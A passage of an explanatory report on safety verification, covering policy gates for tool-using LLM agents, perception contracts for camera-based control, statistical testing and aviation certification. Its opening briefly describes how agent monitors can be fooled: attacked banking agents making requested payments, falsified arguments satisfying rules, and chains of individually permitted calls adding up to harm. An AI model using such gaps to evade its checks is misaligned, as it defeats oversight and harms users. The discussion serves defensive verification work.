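A formal policy can set conditions on which tool an agent uses, the arguments it supplies, the person it acts for, the recorded state of the world and the order of its calls. The gate must receive all of these as data, and the data may be false. For example, if the shop's agent enters a quantity of 50 for a customer who ordered 5, the order satisfies the discount rule. NOMOS reduces this risk by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from claims in the model's output. In an example AWS gives for its text checks, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim an extension. The check may accept the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

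The request also does not include the agent's intent. An agent that copies a customer database to a backup server makes the same call whether it is protecting the data or preparing to leak it. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs with NOMOS, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the user had paid before. The policy permits payments to previous recipients, and the benchmark did not count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

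Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. If the limit is $500 per refund, an agent can refund $400 three times on the same order. A limit on the total refunded per order would stop this, but the system must record that total and lock it during each decision. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds could exceed the limit, just as two requests opened both power lines. Even with this limit, the agent could spread the refunds over several orders. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites attacks that chain individually harmless calls and succeed more than 90 percent of the time. It concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule language can express. If the log omits who received each refund, no rule can limit the total per person.

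## Sensing errors and statistical evidence

The braking theorem concerns d, the true distance to the obstacle, but the car's program receives only an estimate d̂, which a neural network computes from a camera image. At 20 m/s, the program accelerates if d̂ is at least 54.35 metres. Suppose the true distance is 48 metres and the network estimates 55 metres. The program follows its rule exactly, and the car accelerates when it should brake. Even if it brakes fully from the next measurement on, it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

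Engineers could restore the guarantee for the tank by subtracting a fixed sensor error from the limit. A camera's error is harder to bound because it changes with the light, the weather and the car's position.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how far an estimate may differ from the truth in each state. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and his colleagues developed the idea, and Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, set out its theory. Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the network produces in state x under conditions e, such as light and fog. Let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows in that state. Safety then follows from two claims:

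- **Conformance.** For every state x in the invariant and every condition e in a stated range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness.** If the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state still satisfies the invariant.

Correctness involves only the controller and the physics, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. Engineers have to test conformance instead of proving it, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which true state.

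For the car at 20 m/s, the work has three steps:

1. **Prove safety within a band.** Assume that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 percent. A car that accelerates only if d̂ ≥ 1.05 × 54.35 = 57.07 metres is then safe, because the true distance is at least 54.35.
2. **Measure the band.** Engineers photograph obstacles at known distances and count the estimates that are more than 5 percent too high.
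3. **Find the conditions under which it holds.** Suppose the estimates stay within the band in daylight but run up to 12 percent too high in fog. A car 51 metres away could then read 57.1 metres, accelerate, and hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Engineers must either exclude fog from the operational design domain or widen the band.

The band of allowed error can vary from state to state. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. They also recommend checking test drives against the contract as well as watching for accidents. A car may stop in time on a dry road despite an estimate that would have caused a crash on a wet one, and only the check against the contract would reveal the bad estimate.

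### Keeping a lane and landing an aircraft

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, calculated such bands for a simulated electric car. Its network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided these into cells. For each cell they did the following:

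1. They fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates on at least 300 simulated images, to capture its typical bias.
2. They used an optimisation program to find the largest error around that formula with which the steering would never increase the car's tracking error, a number that combines distance from the centre and heading.
3. They ran CBMC, a model checker for C programs, on the steering code, allowing every estimate in the band.
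4. They counted how many of the network's estimates on test images fell within the band.

With the smallest cells, the share of estimates within the band exceeded 90 percent in several places. The share was higher when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because the network's errors varied less. However, few estimates fell within the band near the lane centre. When a car has no tracking error, any error in its next estimate will increase the tracking error, so the permitted error approaches zero near the centre.

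The invariant "stay in the lane" has the opposite effect, since it allows the most error at the centre. A network can therefore pass or fail in the same place depending on which invariant the engineers chose. Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the centre minor because a centred car is in little danger.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for safe conditions. A simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and must stay inside a narrowing corridor. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The algorithm learns a band of estimates from samples, then computes a set containing every path the aircraft could take if its estimates stay within that band. If part of this set lies outside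 the corridor, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, discards lighting conditions that produce poor estimates, and tries again.

After 12 rounds, the method had found a range of lighting conditions for which all the computed paths stay inside the corridor. The range has an irregular shape because certain sun angles make the runway too bright for the network to find its key points in normal background light, but make up for the missing brightness in dim light. All 30 simulated landings under accepted conditions stayed inside the corridor, while 8 of 10 under rejected conditions left it.

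The proof doesn't fully account for those 30 successes. It requires every estimate to lie within the band, but the band contained only 92.4 percent of the sampled estimates. During the 30 landings, it contained 98.6 percent of about 30,000 estimates, which left an average of 14 per landing outside it. One aircraft strayed from the computed paths as a result, though it remained in the corridor, so the aircraft evidently tolerates some estimates outside the band.

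Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that Mitra's team "managed to prove the safety" of lane tracking and aircraft landing. The studies claim less, because they prove correctness but only measure conformance, using simulated images. The article adds that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year.

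A later version uses a Lyapunov function to show that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 metres of its intended path. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, applied it to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. They found conditions under which the proof held for both sets of images.

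A contract can also help during a drive, when the true state is unknown. The program works backward from the current estimate to the true states that could have produced it. If errors are at most 5 percent either way, a reading of 57 metres means a true distance between 54.3 and 60 metres, and the car acts as if it were 54.3. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested this on simulated cruise control in rain, fog and other conditions. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe, and it lengthened the corrected journeys by an average of 2.8 percent. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to estimates that did not conform to the contract, which they had learned from data.

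### Replacing the camera with a generator

Engineers can try to model the images themselves instead of bounding the network's estimates. The VNN-COMP taxiing benchmark, which joins an image generator to a steering network, comes from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues. The steering network alone has 128 inputs, one per pixel, but the combined network has only four (position, heading and two numbers that vary the scene), which is few enough for a verifier to cover every case.

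*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) then used reachability analysis to verify whole runs, with the starting positions and headings divided into 128 × 128 cells.

To make this tractable, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces 200 × 360-pixel colour images from the X-Plane flight simulator to 8 × 16 pixels in greyscale. The first image generator was too complex for the verifier, so the paper trains a smaller network to imitate it. The theorem therefore applies to the smaller network, which approximates the first generator, which in turn approximates the reduced simulator images.

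The verification does not prove that a real camera's images resemble the generated ones. For any given position and heading, only two numbers vary, so the generated images form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A puddle, a skid mark or another aircraft's shadow can move the real image off that surface. If every real image lay within a known small distance of a generated one, a verifier could cover the difference by allowing small changes to each pixel. But proving that limit would require a description of real images, which engineers lack.

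The resemblance between generated and real camera images can at least be tested. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* compares the perception network's position estimates from generated frames with the true positions. This is a better test than whether the images look realistic, because the controller acts only on the estimates. The paper also describes a 2025 project that applied verification to larger generators, including one that produces colour images. Verifiers can handle more realistic generators than in 2021, but the evidence that generated images match those from a real camera still comes from samples.

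### What failure-free tests show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. For the 30 successful simulated landings, the exact bound is 9.5 percent. A system that failed one landing in eleven would pass such a test about 6 percent of the time.

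If some trials fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true success rate is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where p̂ is the measured rate. Li, Yang and colleagues used about 40,000 samples and δ = 0.001, so the margin is 0.9 percentage points and the true conformance should be at least 91.5 percent. Strictly, the inequality assumes that the band was fixed before anyone drew the samples. Their algorithm fits the band to the same samples, so a count on fresh images would be stronger evidence.

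Passenger aircraft have a much stricter target of no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system per 10⁹ flight hours. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of T hours without failure is e^(−λT), so showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, and a change to the software restarts the count unless engineers can show that the earlier hours still apply.

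Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They added that running several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because testing whether the programs fail independently would take just as long.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should expect only an even chance of another t hours without failure. Much greater confidence would require strong evidence from before the test. A proof can supply some of that evidence for ordinary code, but for a camera network the proof assumes conformance, so evidence for conformance still has to come from testing.

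### From frames to hours

If engineers test a car's perception contract on 30,000 independent frames and find no violations, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most 10⁻⁴ per frame. For a camera that records 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, this bound allows an average of up to 3.6 violations an hour.

How dangerous a given error rate is depends on how long each error lasts. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per frame, the estimates are wrong for an average of 0.36 seconds per hour. This could mean an average of 3.6 separate errors per hour, each lasting a tenth of a second before the next frame corrects it. It could also mean one five-second error every 14 hours, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres. Testing individual frames cannot distinguish these cases, so engineers also need a model of how long errors last.

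The same correlation weakens the test if the frames come from continuous video. At 10 frames a second, 30,000 frames take 50 minutes to record. If conditions change little over about five seconds, the recording contains around 600 independent trials. The bound then rises from 0.01 to 0.5 percent, which allows up to 18 seconds of wrong estimates an hour. If the sun shone for all 50 minutes, the test provides no evidence about errors in fog.

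### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, attaches an error range to each estimate without any assumption about how the network works. For the car it might go like this:

1. Collect 99 images with known distances that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the error |d̂ − d| for each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th, which might be 1.8 metres.
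4. For the next image, report the distance as d̂ ± 1.8 metres.

This range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 95 percent. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. For n images and a permitted miss rate α, the method takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up. Conformal prediction is therefore subject to the limit that Butler and Finelli described, because a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ needs about a billion images. With fewer, the position is past the end of the list.

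The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the images is equally probable. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, since an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. The car's steering also affects what its camera records next.

The 95 percent is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 10 percent of the calibration images show fog, and the range contains the true distance in 99 percent of clear images but only 59 percent of foggy ones. The average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95 percent. If the car then moves to a coast where half the images show fog, the average drops to 79 percent, and misses become about four times as common.

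Such a difference between test and deployment conditions is called distribution shift. If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give foggy calibration images more weight, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes. Reweighting can't help with snow if no calibration image shows it. In medicine, as *Science of Safe AI* points out, every new patient may differ from those in the training data.

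Conformal prediction is also the source of the probabilistic guarantees that NNV gives for large networks, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

### Detecting a departure from the tested conditions

Perception contracts and conformal ranges both require a way to detect when the vehicle has left the conditions in which engineers tested it. Speed, location and rain are easy to check with ordinary sensors. Combinations of conditions are harder to check, such as the sun angles that made the landing network fail only in certain background light, so a domain monitor may also look for images unlike those in the test set.

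Such a monitor can miss a departure or raise a false alarm, and making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove most of them, but it would also delay every genuine warning by about a second, or 20 metres of travel at 20 m/s.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured how well one method separates familiar from unfamiliar environments. In their synthetic task, an agent must reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They recorded how often each estimate occurs in each part of the space, allowed for sampling error, and calculated the worst-case chance of success. For a new environment, they then calculated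 the probability that its error frequencies fit the verified model.

This score ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 in four tests without a shift and was zero in ten shifted environments. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 therefore gives no missed or false alarms in these tests. Even if the fourteen cases were a random sample of the conditions the system will operate in, the 95 percent upper bounds would be 26 percent for the missed-alarm rate and 53 percent for the false-alarm rate.

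Peper and colleagues also excluded smaller shifts, the hardest cases, because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model. A monitor is most useful before performance drops sharply, but in the ten shifted environments that remained, the agent already failed about half the time or more, compared with no failures in 1,000 runs without a shift.

The score is also a median over all parts of the space, so it may barely change even if the estimates are badly wrong in a third of the places the agent might be. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest score is unreliable where data are scarce, but their theorem applies to the more conservative version, which uses the lowest score.

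The method also requires about a thousand runs in the new environment with the true states recorded. Engineers could use it to decide whether a robot is ready for a new site, but it couldn't provide a warning when a car has just driven into fog.

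## From verified parts to a whole system

Whether a car hits an obstacle depends on its camera, controller, brakes and road together, so a proof about any one of them leaves the question open. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the usual way to combine such partial results. Engineers give each component a contract, which pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. The component satisfies its contract if G holds in every run in which A holds. The braking car might have these contracts:

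- Camera: in daylight, the estimated distance is at most 5 percent too high.
- Controller: if the estimate is at most 5 percent too high, the car accelerates only when the true distance allows it.
- Brakes: on a dry road, the car slows by at least 5 m/s² whenever the controller brakes.

The camera guarantees what the controller assumes, so the combined claim no longer needs that assumption. The braking theorem then turns the guarantees into a contract for the whole car: if it is daylight, the road is dry and the car starts with room to stop, it does not hit the obstacle. No component can guarantee these three conditions, so the car's operators have to make sure they hold. As with any perception contract, engineers can prove the controller's part but only test the camera's.

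Sometimes two components each assume what the other guarantees. Suppose the camera's estimates are accurate as long as the car moves smoothly, and the controller moves the car smoothly as long as the estimates are accurate. These two statements don't prove that the car moves smoothly or that the estimates are accurate, because a jerking car with bad estimates satisfies both. The argument works if the contracts refer to time. If smooth movement up to now guarantees that the next estimate is accurate, and accurate estimates up to now guarantee that the next movement is smooth, then neither component can be the first to fail, so by induction neither ever fails. Misra and Chandy (1981) published a rule of this kind for networks of processes.

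This reasoning is valid for safety properties but not for liveness. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and each robot's contract requires it to go through eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, both satisfy their contracts and neither gets through.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines contracts backed by different kinds of evidence. In their main example, a simulated car drives behind another at up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) and must stay more than 5 metres away. A radar, a laser and a camera measure the distance, and the car uses the median of their readings. The argument rests on these contracts:

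| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
| The laser is accurate to 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
| The filter returns the median reading | Lean proof |
| The median is accurate to 0.1 metres in all other conditions | Simulation |
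| The controller brakes fully if the measured distance is too short | Lean proof |
| Full braking takes 0.9 m/s off the speed at each time step, or stops the car | Assumed to hold with at least 99 percent probability |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |

A further Lean proof shows that these contracts together imply the requirement to keep 5 metres away.

The median makes the manufacturers' guarantees useful. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median cannot lie outside the range between their readings, so it is also within 0.1 metres. This holds whatever the camera reads.

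Both guarantees apply in 35 percent of the scenarios. The tool counts those as successes and simulates only the other 65 percent. After eight hours, it had established that the measured distance is accurate in at least 95.59 percent of scenarios. The brakes may violate their contract in another 1 percent, so the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 percent. Each of the two inputs has 99.9 percent confidence, and multiplying them gives 99.8 percent for the result. When Vin and colleagues instead simulated all conditions for eight hours, the bound was only 91.55 percent. They report that their method exceeded that bound within 15 minutes.

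Judging by the published logs, skipping simulations explains little of this gain. With the skipped scenarios included, the tool's run had 197 failures in 5,519 scenarios, or 3.6 percent. The baseline had 220 in 3,594, or 6.1 percent, although both runs used the same scenario file and checked the same accuracy. The difference is far too large to be chance. Extra samples reduce the uncertainty about a failure rate but don't change the rate. With a failure rate of 3.6 percent, the baseline's bound would have been about 94.4 percent even with its smaller sample. Perhaps the simulated sensors violate their guarantees in conditions where the analysis assumes they hold, or perhaps the runs differed in some other way.

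The second example doesn't have this problem. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind, and its sensors and motors have guarantees that together cover 53 percent of scenes. Neither run had a failure. The bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 percent, about what one would expect from counting twice as many scenes.

Writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand took significant time, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates every theorem statement from the contracts, so an AI prover cannot change what it has to prove.

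Both bounds apply to a simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their sensor guarantees and the 99 percent figure for the brakes are placeholders for evidence that real manufacturers would have to supply.

### When failures share a cause

In the car-following example, measuring and braking must both work, so the probability that the system fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. This bound holds even if the failures are related.

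The calculation for a backup is less forgiving. Suppose a system has two channels and fails only if both do. If each fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. But suppose 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables both. If p is the failure probability of one channel and β the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

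βp + ((1 − β)p)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 9 × 10⁻⁹.

That is about 500 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third channel barely helps if the same cause disables it too. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, which comes from Fleming's (1975) work on redundant safety systems.

Butler and Finelli pointed out that claims of independence are hard to test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the joint failure probability is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 600,000 trials without a joint failure, and showing that it is at most 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million.

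For design errors in software, β is close to 1 if the channels run identical programs on the same inputs. Using different programs lowers β, but less than one might hope. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students write 27 programs to one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sensors of different types can also share causes of failure, as when heavy snow affects both a laser and a camera.

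### Three accidents

In each of the following accidents, an important component did what its designers had specified. The proofs discussed here are hypothetical and are included to show which assumption or requirement failed.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required. The backup couldn't take over because it ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second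 earlier. The main computer treated the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

A proof could have established that the conversion never fails on an Ariane 4 trajectory. The assumption about the trajectory was false for Ariane 5, where the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error, protected four, and left three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. So a proof that the unit met its specification would have confirmed that it shuts down after an error, but would not have revealed the problem.

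A contract could have revealed the problem. If the software had come with the stated assumption "this number never exceeds 32,767", the engineers would have had to show that Ariane 5's trajectory met it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board similarly recommended identifying and checking every implicit assumption about such values. Testing could also have revealed the problem, but the full-flight simulations used software models instead of the real units.

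On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The collision-avoidance system TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending, as an air traffic controller had instructed. The *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, shows that the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's pilots received the advice. They told the controller about it only 13 seconds before the collision, and TCAS didn't send him its advice directly.

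A proof could have established that the two pieces of advice would separate the aircraft, assuming both crews followed them. The Tupolev's crew did not. There was no clear rule about which instruction to follow. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's finding that following such advice is the only response the design of TCAS allows. But the BFU also found that the rules and instructions from regulators, operators and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory.

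The third case is the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A function called MCAS lowered the aircraft's nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the left angle-of-attack sensor read too high on both flights, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian Airlines one, so MCAS pushed the nose down. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

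A proof could have established that MCAS acts only when the measured angle exceeds its threshold. But the proof would have assumed that the measurement was correct, and one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators found that relying on a single sensor made MCAS vulnerable.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down command and counter it, so it rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls, but it didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that this fault sets off in flight. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, eventually switched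 off the motor that moves the tail surface, and landed. The response Boeing had assumed was therefore possible, but not reliable enough for the aircraft's safety to depend on it. The NTSB called for better methods of checking such assumptions.

### Looking for missing requirements

No proof tool can report that a requirement is missing, so engineers need other ways to look for one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT and her colleagues, does this in four steps:

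1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous states that can lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether a hazard arises if it is absent, if it is wrong for the situation, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. Look for reasons why each of these might happen, such as faulty feedback or conflicting commands.

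For MCAS, an analyst would identify the unsafe case in step 3, a nose-down command when the nose is not too high, and trace it to a faulty sensor in step 4. The analyst would then require that MCAS not act when the two sensors disagree. For Überlingen, the diagram would show one crew receiving commands from two sources. These problems are easy to find after an accident, though, and STPA offers no way to tell whether a list of hazards is complete.

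*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a hazard analysis for a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio link may fail. The worst hazard was a fire or explosion. Much of the project concerned the requirement that the drone be able to retrace its path and land by itself after a failure.

Once engineers have a requirement, a formal language helps to make it precise. NASA's tool FRET accepts sentences in restricted English that specify a condition, a component, a time and a response, and translates them into temporal logic. The engineers of the debris-grasping robot arm wrote its requirements in this form. Software can then look for conflicts between requirements. Take these two for a heated tank:

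- When the level is above 95 litres, the controller shall immediately close the inlet.
- When the temperature is above 80 °C, the controller shall immediately open the inlet.

No controller can satisfy both requirements at 96 litres and 85 °C. The specification also needs a rule for which one takes priority, similar to the rule that was missing at Überlingen.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose using language models to draft such sentences. Their tool, REACT, takes a requirement in ordinary English and produces several restricted-English versions, one for each plausible meaning. It shows the user short scenarios on which the versions disagree. Their example is a NASA rover that must "continue to move" along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. If the user accepts a scenario in which the rover pauses for a pedestrian and then reaches the cone, REACT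 discards any version that forbids stopping. It passes the chosen version to FRET, checks the whole set of requirements for conflicts and generates tests.

This division of labour is sensible because the model proposes meanings and a person chooses one. But the correct meaning may not be among the options, and REACT starts from requirements that somebody has already written. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea and report no measurements of its performance. Their proposed monitor for the rover also relies on CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to determine whether the camera shows a path or a cone. Even if the monitor's logic is exact, its verdict can be wrong when CLIP misclassifies the image.

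### After an update

Contracts also show what engineers must recheck after a change. If a new component satisfies the old contract, the proofs about the other components remain valid.

| Change to the car | What engineers must redo | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained camera network, same error limit | Tests of the network and any proof about its weights | Proofs about the controller and the combination |
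| Retrained camera network, larger error limit | The above, plus the controller's proof with a new threshold | The braking theorem |
| New compiler or processor | Timing measurements and proofs about the binary | Proofs about the source code |
| New roads, same software | Checks that the surroundings satisfy every assumption | Every theorem, though it may no longer apply |

For example, suppose retraining makes the network better on average, but its estimates can now be up to 8 percent too high instead of 5. At 20 m/s, the controller accelerates if the estimate is at least 57.07 metres. The true distance could then be as little as 52.8 metres, less than the 54.35 the car needs. Raising the threshold to 58.7 metres restores the guarantee.

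In the car-following example, the argument about the radar, the laser and the median doesn't depend on the camera. If engineers retrain the camera's network, they have to repeat the simulations for the other 65 percent of scenarios, but the proofs stay valid. If they tested the car as a single unit, they would have to start again after every change.

Changes can also have indirect effects. A new controller may steer the car along different paths, so the camera records different images and its old test results may no longer apply. The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook because nobody has edited anything. For example, Ariane 5's engineers kept software that had worked well and changed the rocket around it.

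### Safety as a property of whole systems

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety exists only at the level of the whole system. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a component is safe without knowing what surrounds it, and a perfectly reliable component can still contribute to an accident. The three accidents support this view. TCAS gave advice that would have separated the aircraft, and the Ariane unit shut down because its specification required it to. A proof that a component meets its specification could even do harm if it made people less likely to question the specification.

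Component proofs can still rule out whole classes of causes. An isolation proof like seL4's rules out memory interference between programs, whether the kernel runs in a helicopter or a pump, so testers can concentrate on where the verified code meets the rest of the system. A stronger component proof might also have saved Ariane 5. If the engineers had required a proof that the conversion handled every possible input, it would have failed until they protected all seven variables, some of which they had left unprotected because of a limit on the computer's workload. With all seven protected, this error could not have shut down the units on any trajectory.

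Proofs also give engineers a list of assumptions to monitor. A proof about MCAS would have relied on a correct angle-of-attack reading, and the aircraft carried a second sensor whose reading differed from the first by at least 20 degrees on both flights. A proof about TCAS would have relied on both crews following its advice. A later version of TCAS checks whether aircraft are following its advice and can reverse the advice if one is not.

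Leveson is right about what a component proof can conclude, but that is a reason to combine such proofs with system-level analysis rather than abandon them. A proof identifies what must hold, and analysts can then examine why it might not. At Überlingen, a proof would have identified the need for the crew's compliance but not the conditions in the control centre, where the BFU found that managers had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested.

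## How regulators treat proofs and learned components

By rating an unwanted nose-down command from MCAS as "major", Boeing also settled how much evidence it owed the authorities. In civil aviation, the worst consequence of a failure determines how rarely it may happen and how strictly engineers must develop any software that could cause it:

| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest average rate per flight hour | Usual software level |
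|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited accidents from all system failures combined to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

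Engineers can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. Nobody can do this for critical software, because confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would take hundreds of thousands of years of operation. Authorities therefore ask for evidence that developers worked with the rigour required for the software's assurance level, rather than setting a failure rate.

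### The objectives of DO-178C

DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual way to supply that evidence. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. It sets 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. For example, requirements must be accurate and consistent, and tests must cover each of them. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work. The manufacturer agrees on a plan with the authority, whose specialists inspect samples of the evidence during the project. The authority approves software only as part of an aircraft or piece of equipment.

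Suppose an aircraft's 100-litre fuel tank uses the controller from the earlier examples, and an overflow could start a catastrophic fire. The software is then Level A. One requirement is that the commanded flow never exceed (100 − x)/10 litres per second, where x is the measured level.

Without a proof, engineers review the requirement and the code, then run tests at levels such as 0, 50, 95.4 and 100 litres, and with faulty readings such as −5 and 130. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "the reading is valid and the level is below 100", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only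 the first false, and one with only the second false. Low coverage means that either a test is missing or some of the code doesn't correspond to any requirement.

### Which tests a proof can replace

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets engineers use a proof for some of this. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the method must be sound, and engineers must state and justify every assumption. For the tank software, the evidence changes as follows:

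| Question | Evidence without a proof | Evidence with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right requirement? | Review | Review |
| Does the code meet it for normal readings? | Tests | Proof |
| Does it meet it for faulty readings? | Tests | Proof, if its assumptions allow such readings |
| Is anything untested or unexplained? | Structural coverage | Analyses of the requirements, data flow and unused code |
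| Does the compiled program behave the same way? | Tests of the compiled program | Proof about the binary, or evidence that compiling preserves the property |
| Does it work on the aircraft's computer? | Tests on that computer | Tests on that computer |

A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. Engineers must instead show that they have verified each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data flows only where they intended, and that there is no code the requirements don't call for. Checking that the set of requirements is complete should expose a controller that never opens the inlet, since that controller always meets the flow limit.

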